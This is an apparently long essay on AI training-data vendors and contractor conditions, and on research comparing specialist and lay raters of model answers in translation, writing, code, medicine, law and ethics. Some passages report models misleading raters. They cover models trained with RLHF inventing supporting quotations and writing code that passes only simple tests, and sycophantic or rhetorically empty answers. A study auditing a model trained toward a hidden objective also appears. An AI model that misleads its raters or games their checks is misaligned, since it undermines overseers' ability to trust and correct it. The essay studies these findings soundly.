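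Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* quotes an anonymous former employee who alleged that a 23-year-old manager at Mercor relied on his father for expertise on a project for Anthropic. The project required PhD-level computer science, and according to the former employee, the father was the only expert the manager knew and did most of the work. Forbes had reported that the manager sent his father and brother hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. Mercor fired the manager, and its spokesperson said the founders hadn't known about the practice of paying contractors this way, but she didn't address who had done the work. If the story is true, the father, who may well have been an excellent computer scientist, got the job because of his son, and the customer was relying on one man's knowledge instead of a group's.

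### Projects that stop overnight

On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors on a Meta project called Musen that the project was ending because of "project scope changes", according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak. Mercor soon offered the contractors places on a project called Nova for $16 an hour, down from $21. Futurism described the two projects as extremely similar. Two workers who received the offer said Mercor's email justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and more hours. Mercor called the reporting inaccurate but wouldn't say what was wrong with it, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. The company stressed that such work is temporary.

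Mercor's Musen project paid 5,000 people $21 an hour. It was a substantial part of the company's business, since Mercor had only about 30,000 people working in a typical week a few months later. The rate is well below what Mercor advertises for doctors and lawyers.

Outlier's contractors have similar complaints, though the evidence is weaker. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week, summarising a December 2025 investigation, reported that effective pay fell from about $50 an hour to about $20. One project allowed contractors three minutes of work every two days, for 99 cents. Some reported 40 hours of unpaid training. In an article that Longreads recommended, the television writer Ruth Fowler described joining and losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

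Closures like these mainly hurt the workers, but they can also reduce the quality of the data. A physician who has learned a project's long instructions is more useful in her third month than in her first week, and anyone who replaces her has to learn those instructions from the start.

The way vendors release work also affects who does it. On Katya's second project at Mercor, managers would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone would drop what they were doing and rush to take as many as possible before they ran out. Almost Social quotes a contractor who asked, after an announcement at seven in the evening, how long the tasks would last, and another who asked whether there would be time to sleep. Nobody answered, so the contractors exchanged tips on staying awake. A cardiologist with a morning clinic can't compete on those terms. The work goes to people who are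 free at that moment, often because they have lost their jobs, and some of them will be rating answers at three in the morning. Some unemployed professionals are very good at their work, but releasing tasks this way doesn't select for skill.

### xAI replaces generalists with specialists

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, employed raters directly and called them tutors. On 12 September 2025, it laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its data annotation team, according to Business Insider reporting summarised in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. xAI said in an email that it wanted more "specialist AI tutors". It planned to expand its team of specialists in fields such as science, medicine and finance tenfold, according to The Decoder. Asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post on X about its recruitment, Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds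 of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reported.

The night before, xAI had asked staff to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by the next morning. More than 200 completed them. If the total was close to 200, xAI can't have used the tests to decide who kept most of the thousand remaining jobs. An overnight test is also an imperfect check on expertise, since people can look up the answers and a tired expert may do badly.

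Still, xAI's decision is interesting because a developer sees how well its models do after training. xAI was prepared to lose a third of its raters to pay for specialists, which suggests that it expected specialists to be more useful. It may have been wrong, or it may have wanted to save money and chosen an attractive explanation. In June 2026, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported that xAI had stopped hiring specialists. The report is unconfirmed, and even if it is right, xAI could have stopped because specialists had disappointed it or because it had enough of them.

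### When the work fits the expertise

Tasha Kozak has been a social worker for more than a decade and works in public schools around Tampa, Florida. In the evenings, she writes tasks for Mercor based on invented cases from her field, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*. In one task, the model has to write the developmental and social history of a primary school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The file for this task contains school records, a medical report and notes from interviews with the child and a parent. Kozak's team has about 40 people. A second team reviews the model's answers, and another adds information about the training process.

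Somebody without Kozak's experience would have trouble inventing such a file, because they wouldn't know what a school asks for or which details matter. She still practises, the task matches her job, and she earns as much from 20 hours a week with Mercor as from 40 hours with families. So the first three links seem to hold in her case. But she estimates that about 70% of good social work is the human part, such as listening and forming a connection, and a written case file conveys little of that, however expert its author.

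Mercor also runs what it calls "world-building" projects for groups of lawyers, teachers, bankers and other professionals. They act as a real team, with their own email accounts and calendars, and produce a hundred or more documents. One group invented a mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team then used the presentations, minutes and financial forecasts to write tasks that a model would fail. This work draws on knowledge that professionals rarely write down, such as which figures a sceptical board member will question first. But one participant recalled working 16 hours a day for several days, and the quality of the documents may have suffered.

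Katya liked her first project, and Chris's first paid job for an AI company was to write a whole science-fiction screenplay, which is close to his profession. In a passage of his feature quoted by Longreads, Dzieza writes that workers who have the right expertise and are fast and lucky can earn decent money. Whether a vendor makes good use of a professional's time can therefore depend on the project.

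### How common the failures are, and what reached the models

Even if everyone Dzieza interviewed had worked for Mercor, they would make up only about one in a thousand of the people active there in a typical week. They also weren't a random sample. If half of all contractors had seen their time limits cut, and this made them ten times as likely to talk to a reporter, about 91% of interviewees would describe such cuts. Fear of retaliation has the opposite effect, making workers less likely to report problems. Most of the workers in Dzieza's feature asked for false names because of it, and others presumably said nothing. The accounts also come mainly from Mercor, Scale AI and GlobalLogic, so they are poor evidence about Surge AI or Prolific.

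It is even harder to tell how much of the bad data reached a model. Scale AI says it removed spam before delivery, and customers can run their own checks. Suppose that out of 100 submissions, 70 are sound, 15 are gibberish and 15 come from a chatbot, and that a filter catches 95% of the gibberish but only 40% of the chatbot's fluent text, and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound work. About 76 submissions remain, and nearly 10 of those are bad. Almost all of the bad ones were written by the chatbot, and their fluent text is more likely than gibberish to mislead a reward model.

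Google and OpenAI stopped working with Scale AI in 2025, after their competitor Meta had bought 49% of the company. According to the newsletter, they cited competitive concerns, so their leaving doesn't settle whether Scale provided expertise either. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains some of the errors in Google's AI-written search summaries, but offers no evidence of a connection.

Spam filters also miss honest mistakes by raters who lack specialist knowledge. A conscientious generalist might have to rate an answer about blood thinners because the guidelines forbid skipping it. If she writes clearly, works the full time and uses no chatbot, her work would pass every check for spam. It would do harm only if she judged the answer less accurately than a cardiologist would have.

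## Whether specialists judge model answers better than lay raters

Several research teams have given the same texts, programs or medical answers to both specialists and lay raters. The two groups often disagree, but that alone doesn't show which group is right. The most useful studies have an independent check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced this question before today's chatbots existed. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that machines translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their raters were "bilingual crowd workers", and *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) objects that nobody had described these workers' linguistic expertise. The paper repeats the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual speakers with no translation qualifications. An earlier project covering 11 languages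 had found that crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected them very little. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) repeats a likely reason, that people without translation training miss subtle differences.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, run at Google. The comparison used English news articles with ten German translations, three by people and seven by machines. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored each of the 1,418 segments on the same scale from 0 to 6.

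| German translation | Crowdworkers' score and rank | Professionals' score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) |
| Human translation that paraphrases freely | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) |

Crowdworkers rated the best human translation 0.20 points better than the best machine translation, while professionals rated the gap at 1.21 points. For Chinese-to-English translation, crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations.

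Random mistakes probably don't explain the result, because each crowd score for German is an average of about 1,400 ratings. The crowdworkers probably shared a bias. Freitag and colleagues think the crowdworkers preferred literal translations, which are easier to check, and so marked down the free paraphrase. A second group of professionals, who marked individual errors instead of giving scores, produced nearly the same ranking as the first. That shows professionals agree with each other, but both groups came from the same profession.

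The systems are from 2020 and long out of date. Lay raters probably have more trouble judging better systems, because the remaining errors are harder to see.

### Creative writing

Creative writing has no correct answer to check against. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading US graduate programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 of the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

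The models first worked from instructions and examples alone. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means they trained it further, on individual authors' complete works. They report the results as odds ratios. If $p$ is the probability that a reader picks the AI excerpt, these correspond to

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Before fine-tuning, the odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13 among trained writers and 1.82 among general readers. The first column below is converted from these ratios, and the second comes from the researchers' own estimates.

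| Readers | Picked AI before fine-tuning | Picked AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, a developer would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two groups' judgments. The trained writers were also far more consistent with one another, with a kappa of 0.41 on writing quality compared with 0.08 among general readers. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these values mean that two trained writers agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

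In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges often gave as a reason that an excerpt flowed well or was easier to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

The trained writers were partly reacting to signs of machine writing, such as clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the model's excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards, when the writers' preference for human work also disappeared. The trained writers had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own, but people from similar programmes may share a taste in prose. Trained writers would therefore give a developer more consistent preference data, and probably fewer clichés, but a publisher of popular novels might reasonably prefer the general readers' judgments.

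### Code

Programs are easier to check. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave 18 software developers pairs of programs, one known to be better than the other. Tests showed which program was correct, a count of processor instructions showed which was more efficient, and an analysis tool showed which was more secure. Three developers judged each pair by majority vote.

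They scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and only 59.7% on security. The security score is low because the developers called 73.9% of those pairs equally secure, and the researchers counted each tie as half right. On the other 26.1%, the developers must have been right about 87% of the time:

$$\frac{0.597 - 0.739/2}{0.261} \approx 0.87$$

They mostly failed to see a difference between the programs, rather than picking the vulnerable one, and none of them reported low confidence. A good programmer can be close to a lay rater on security, and Liu, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the field may need its own specialists.

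This study had no lay raters, so it shows what developers can do but not how much better they are than anyone else. Each developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so having three of them judge a pair took 23.4 minutes and cost $6.10 at California's minimum wage. At $100 an hour, it would cost $39. The best AI models of 2024 scored over 99% on the security pairs and below 70% on correctness, but models have improved so much since then that the correctness score is a poor guide to current ones.

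Developers can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it works. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers compared ChatGPT's answers with answers from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. They preferred ChatGPT in 203 of 300 ratings, and their preferences didn't follow their own ratings of correctness. Specialists who can spot an error may still ignore it when asked only which answer they prefer.

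### Medicine and law

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* is the study closest to the cardiologist's case. A beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator judged physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time, but they agreed far less about errors.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found factual errors in ChatGPT's answer | Found factual errors in the physician's answer |
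|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

Agreement between the evaluators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94 for preferences and 0.49 for errors. A developer who bought only comparisons would therefore have got almost the same data from the beginner as from the expert. The expert added information only when asked to list errors, and even then the number found didn't rise steadily with expertise, since the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did. It is also unclear who was right about the disputed errors. The preferences were so lopsided that these pairs must have been easy to judge, and two chatbot answers of similar quality would be a harder test.

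*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and barely distinguished between them. With ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople trusted the more accurate answers more. Both groups were very small, and the laypeople were about 25 on average. The two groups also mostly rated different qualities, so the study can't establish how accurately each group judged the answers.

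Lay raters' trouble with inaccurate answers is clearer in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). Participants gave doctors' answers an average trust rating of 3.85. Low-accuracy AI answers got 4.06, which wasn't significantly different, and high-accuracy AI answers got a slightly higher 4.26. A reward model trained on these ratings would not have learned to score doctors' answers above inaccurate AI answers.

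The evidence on law is weaker. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports three experiments with 288 laypeople in total. When they didn't know who had written the legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, although they could tell the two apart more often than chance. But no lawyers rated the advice, and the laypeople may sometimes have been right to prefer the model's. Laypeople's willingness to act on a model's legal advice is a reason to have a lawyer check it, but the experiments don't measure how much better a lawyer would judge it.

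### How a wrong answer wins

A lay rater who can't check a claim has to judge it by what she can see, such as tone, length and apparent confidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with crowdworkers from Prolific. One group marked errors in 900 model outputs, and another gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, much more than factual errors did.

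The researchers then told models to answer either cautiously or with authority. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. In the painkiller example, a rater like this would mark down "this may raise your risk of bleeding, so check with a pharmacist" for sounding unsure.

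The "experts" here were the researchers, who expected a particular result and weren't specialists in the subjects of the answers. The comparison is therefore more between quick and careful checking than between lay and specialist knowledge.

The time raters have may matter as much as their knowledge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers about long stories. Each had three minutes and a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Someone reading at an ordinary speed would get through about a fifth of that. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. People without time limits had decided the correct answers about the stories and written the tests that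 determined whether the programs were correct.

The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers hardly became more correct.

| Task | Raters' errors before RLHF | Raters' errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

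The highest of these error rates is worse than random guessing would produce. The models had learned to invent supporting quotations for wrong answers and to write programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

This result became well known, but the training part of it is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the stories had been cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story. Under those conditions, training can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When they repeated the experiment with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

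Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human raters. They also accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people. Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF caused such a large effect, but it doesn't account for the raters' mistakes before RLHF, when they approved more than 40% of the wrong answers about the stories.

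Later work still suggests some effect of this kind. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF. But on a test about shopping advice, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Training, hindsight and other aids

Some aids, such as training, help lay raters look past style. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), five students of English got 81% of 20 test items right by majority vote before training. After training, they averaged 90% individually on 100 items. The size of the gain is uncertain because the items were different, but the comparison probably understates it, since a majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters.

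Explanations can help or harm raters' judgment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. The AI was right half the time. People who saw only arguments for its answer had a very high rate of false trust, while those who saw arguments for and against it had the lowest. For the warm answer about the painkiller, a second model could point out that it doesn't mention bleeding, and the rater could look that up. When DeepMind gave Sparrow's raters search results, however, it found that looking things up has limits.

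Another approach is to let raters see how advice turns out. In *RLHS* (2025), a study of shopping advice, people rated a chatbot just after deciding whether to buy something and again after learning more about how the purchase would turn out. Their satisfaction with the ordinary RLHF model fell sharply the second time. Training a model on feedback given with hindsight led to more truthful advice and better purchases. Part of a cardiologist's value to a developer is that she can foresee a harm such as bleeding before it happens.

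AI can also do some of the work. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), experts extracting information from medical records took 12.0 minutes when they started from a language model's draft, down from 16.2 without one, and non-experts benefited even more. But models that replace raters can also be swayed by style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

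Rubrics can help lay raters as well. A careful person could probably check an answer against a criterion such as "must mention the risk of bleeding" about as reliably as the language model that graded answers in OpenAI's HealthBench. But a rubric can't help raters catch a danger its writer didn't think of, and any chatbot answer can contain a new mistake.

### Whether the degree itself predicts accuracy

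In most of these comparisons, the specialists have other advantages besides their credentials. For German, Freitag and colleagues used six professional translators, who each rated about 7,000 segments, and 276 crowdworkers, who each rated about 51. By the end, the professionals had roughly 140 times as much practice at the task, as well as better training beforehand, and the study can't separate the effects of practice and training.

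Credentials seem to matter less when researchers select lay raters by tested skill. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* describes a contest open to anyone, in which players looked for B-lines, a sign of possible fluid in the lungs. The combined opinions of the best performers matched or beat those of individual credentialed experts, whose accuracy varied considerably. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, crowdworkers judged photographs of the back of the eye after a short training exercise. Measured against expert grading, their sensitivity was 87%, but their specificity was only 71%, so they raised many false alarms.

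These are narrow visual tasks that a person can learn from examples without knowing much medicine, but a chatbot's answer about blood thinners could be wrong about any of hundreds of drugs. Task training might teach a student the twenty most common mistakes, while a cardiologist's degree and practice would also cover many that the training left out. This is an argument for the degree, but it is untested here.

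Buyers and vendors already act on their own guesses about whether specialists judge better. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used raters from a professional annotation company who had degrees in subjects such as law and business administration. Two of their tasks involved medical text, but the paper says these needed no medical expertise because detailed guidelines and explicit patterns in the text were enough. That's plausible for labelling, but it is an assumption and not the result of a comparison with doctors.

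None of these studies compares the accuracy of people with and without an advanced degree on the same model answers after the same task training, so it is still unclear how much the degree alone helps. A vendor could test this cheaply by training 30 physicians and 30 careful graduates in the same way, then giving both groups the same amount of time to judge answers with known errors.

### Choosing raters by task

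The intended user is the best judge of some qualities of an answer, such as whether they find it clear. Patients in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* rated a language model's answers to questions about weight-loss surgery as clearer, more complete and more empathetic than physicians' answers. They also found the model's answers a little too long and the physicians' too short.

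Professional status may make little difference to overall ratings of empathy. A meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that patients, clinicians and third parties all tended to rate AI replies as more empathetic than physicians' replies. But expertise in communication can matter when raters judge a specific aspect of a reply. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers sometimes disagreed about whether the same reply dismissed or validated a person's feelings, in conversations where no two experts did.

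| What the rater judges | Best choice on current evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a translation | Professional translators | They also had far more practice at the task |
| Literary quality | Trained writers for consistency, general readers for popular appeal | There is no correct answer |
| Whether code works | Tests first, then developers | No comparison with lay raters |
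| Security of code | Security specialists or analysis tools | The study tested only general developers |
| Medical facts | Physicians, asked to list errors | Small studies, and experts disagree about errors |
| Legal accuracy | Probably lawyers | No lawyers rated the advice |
| Narrow labels with clear rules | Lay raters who have passed a test | Mostly images and short texts |
| Clarity and usefulness to a patient | Patients | Patients may like a wrong answer |

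Developers can also save money by using specialists only on items that divide the lay raters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one expert re-labelled 120 items that crowdworkers had already labelled. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the 81 items where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% of the 39 where it was split. Sending the expert only the split items would have caught 11 of the 14 disagreements with about a third of the work.

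Specialists can also disagree on hard items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. A single expert's verdict on such an item is less reliable than her credentials suggest, so the developer may need two or three experts.

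Sending a cardiologist only the answers that lay raters disagree on saves money, but this is riskier for medical answers than for hate speech, because she never sees an answer that misleads all the lay raters. A developer that does this should therefore also send her a random sample of the answers they agree on.

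## Whether there is expertise in ethics and safety to supply

A developer can test whether a cardiologist knows which painkillers are dangerous with a blood thinner, because medical research can settle the answer. It is harder to say how to test ethical or safety expertise. Without such a test, a developer can't tell whether a vendor has supplied that expertise.

### Four kinds of safety expertise

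Vendors and developers use "safety" for at least four kinds of work. The most common is applying a content policy. A rater decides whether an answer breaks one of the developer's rules, such as a ban on instructions for self-harm. This work has right answers because the policy's writers can rule on any case, and a vendor can test its raters against those rulings. Lay raters can learn to do it, as DeepMind's did with the rules for Sparrow. But the skill is predicting those rulings, so a rater can score perfectly on the test even if the policy is bad.

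Clinical judgement of risk is the skill of telling whether someone who asks about a lethal dose is in danger, and how a chatbot should respond. A right answer exists in principle, since the person either comes to harm or doesn't, but the rater never finds out which, and clinicians are poor at predicting it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement of suicide risk was only marginally better than chance. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a bit more positive, but it also reports that unaided clinicians miss many people who later attempt suicide, and that most of the people they flag don't go on to attempt it. A developer can therefore test whether a psychiatrist follows accepted practice, but can hardly test whether her ratings would prevent deaths.

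A rater needs technical knowledge of fields such as biology and computer security to tell whether an answer would really help somebody make a weapon or break into a network. Most of these questions have factual answers. A security specialist can run an attack on an isolated machine to see if it works, but nobody can responsibly check an answer about a pathogen by making the pathogen, so biologists have to rely on published research and their own laboratory experience. Testing raters' expertise can also be dangerous, because a test question about whether a recipe works may need a working recipe, which a vendor can't send to thousands of contractors. Nobody can grade a rater's forecast of whether an answer would make the difference for a particular attacker.

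Alignment researchers study whether models pursue the aims that developers intend, and how to notice when they don't. Their skill at noticing can be tested by planting a fault in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth had less access to the model, so the exercise tested access as well as skill. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance what there is to find. This expertise is more useful for designing training and tests than for rating answers one at a time, which is what vendors mostly sell.

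A vendor that advertises "safety experts" could mean any of these people, but their skills aren't interchangeable. A specialist in network attacks, for example, may not know how to respond to a suicidal teenager.

### The case for moral experts

None of these skills is enough to decide whether a policy allows and forbids the right things. That is partly a moral question, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on moral questions.

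In the mid-twentieth century, well-known British philosophers such as C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer denied that their profession gave them any special authority about right and wrong. Peter Singer replied in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). His argument can be set out in four premises:

1. To decide what she ought to do, a conscientious person has to gather the facts, work out which of them matter, and reason from them without favouring herself.
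2. Philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments, and moral philosophers also know the relevant concepts and theories.
3. Moral philosophers can spend their working day on such questions, and most people can't.
4. Somebody with these advantages will reach a sound conclusion more often than somebody without them.

Singer's argument implies that moral philosophers should tend to judge moral questions better than other people. He doesn't claim that they are always right or that they behave better.

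Even if Singer is right, his argument gives little support to hiring philosophers as ordinary raters. A philosopher with ninety seconds per answer no longer has the advantage of extra time to think, and she knows no more about the user than anyone else. The argument supports hiring her to spend months working on a set of written principles much better, as Anthropic's philosophers did for Claude's constitution.

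The best-known objection to the idea of expertise in ethics is that trained philosophers disagree. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of philosophers supported each of the three main theories of ethics. These theories differ on what makes an act right, so if one of them is correct, most philosophers have the wrong theory.

But people with different theories can still agree about cases. In the same survey, about 82% of respondents thought first-trimester abortion was permissible in ordinary circumstances and 13% thought it was impermissible, which is much wider agreement than among the public in many countries. A defender of Singer could take this as a sign of expertise, but it could equally reflect who becomes a philosopher, since academics tend to share a social background and political views.

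Cardiologists disagree too, but a clinical trial can show which of them was right. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that ethics has no such independent check. To find out whether an ethicist is reliable, a developer has to compare her verdicts with verdicts it already accepts. The fourth premise may still be true, but the developer can't confirm it for the person it is about to hire. If it picks the ethicist whose views seem sensible to its own staff, she will mostly be extending their judgement, regardless of her training.

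Another objection is that even if moral experts exist, it is doubtful that other people should defer to them. Suppose someone stops eating meat only because an ethicist told her it was wrong, and she can't say why. Many philosophers think something is missing here that wouldn't be missing if she had taken a doctor's word about a drug. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that she lacks moral understanding, which simply being told that something is wrong doesn't provide.

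This counts against training a chatbot to give an ethicist's verdicts, but much less against using the ethicist's reasons. In the case of the patient who understands the risks, refuses the blood thinner and wants help explaining this to her family, an ethicist might notice that the family's fear deserves an answer even though the decision isn't theirs, and that the patient may want to say she could change her mind. The ethicist can put these points in a rubric or a written answer, and if the chatbot raises them, the patient can judge them for herself.

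### How philosophers do in experiments

Psychologists can test whether irrelevant details change people's moral judgements, although they can't mark those judgements as right or wrong. Showing a rater the same item twice also tests consistency.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested for moral expertise in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), using pairs of imaginary cases. In the most famous pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can push one person in front of it. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered the pushing case. The order of the cases has no bearing on whether either act is wrong, so it should affect moral experts less than other people.

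The order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected academics in other fields and people outside universities. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This casts some doubt on the second premise of Singer's argument, because some of the philosophers seem to have chosen principles to fit their reactions to the cases, when they are supposed to use principles to correct those reactions.

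*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tested whether more time to think would make philosophers' judgments less biased. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case. The study also tested framing by describing the same outcomes of a public health programme either as lives saved or as deaths. The delay didn't reduce the effect of framing or of the order in which cases were presented. Nor were these effects smaller among philosophers who reported having a settled opinion or specialising in the issue.

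Regina Rini's *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015) objects to the use of famous cases. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years isn't doing the same task as someone who has never heard of it, so comparing the two groups tells us little about expertise. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it explains less well why the order of the cases affected the philosophers at all. We would expect people who remember a settled opinion to repeat it whatever the order.

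Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann ran a broader test of five biases and found that expert ethicists showed some of them, but in some cases did slightly better than laypeople (*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, 2022). That slight advantage wouldn't justify charging much more for ethicists' work.

These experiments measure stability, which is only part of good judgement, so a rater who consistently held a terrible opinion would pass all of them. The cases are also very different from ordinary rating work, where an ethicist's main contribution may be to notice something that others overlook. Still, raters judge hundreds of items in a row, so order effects could matter a good deal. A simple remedy for both philosophers and lay raters is to show each rater the items in a different order.

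In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The study is evidence of how advice comes across, as the word "perceived" in its title indicates. Lay raters also trusted inaccurate medical answers about as much as doctors' answers, and in medicine someone could at least check the facts. Developers train models like GPT-4o on people's approval, so it isn't surprising that people approve of the models' answers, whereas a newspaper columnist is allowed to be dry or to annoy readers. The study doesn't show whether the model reasons about ethics better or worse than Appiah. It does suggest that a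 vendor couldn't demonstrate its ethicists' value by showing that users like their answers best, because users might prefer the model's.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Clinical judgement should be an easier case than moral philosophy, because psychiatrists share a training, a diagnostic manual and professional guidelines. Jafari and colleagues tested whether this shared background is enough for psychiatrists to agree about chatbots. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, for a total of 360 answers.

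Three certified psychiatrists then rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored eight factors on five-point scales with written descriptions. Two were the potential severity and the likelihood of harm. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

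The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ covers everything else, including mistakes. By convention, a score below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists scored from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening.

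Averaging over more psychiatrists would make the ratings more stable. If a single rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ similar raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

To reach 0.75, which counts as excellent, a developer would need eight psychiatrists per answer for active listening and 32 for boundaries. That is expensive, and Jafari and colleagues think it would not solve the problem, because the average might be a standard that no psychiatrist holds.

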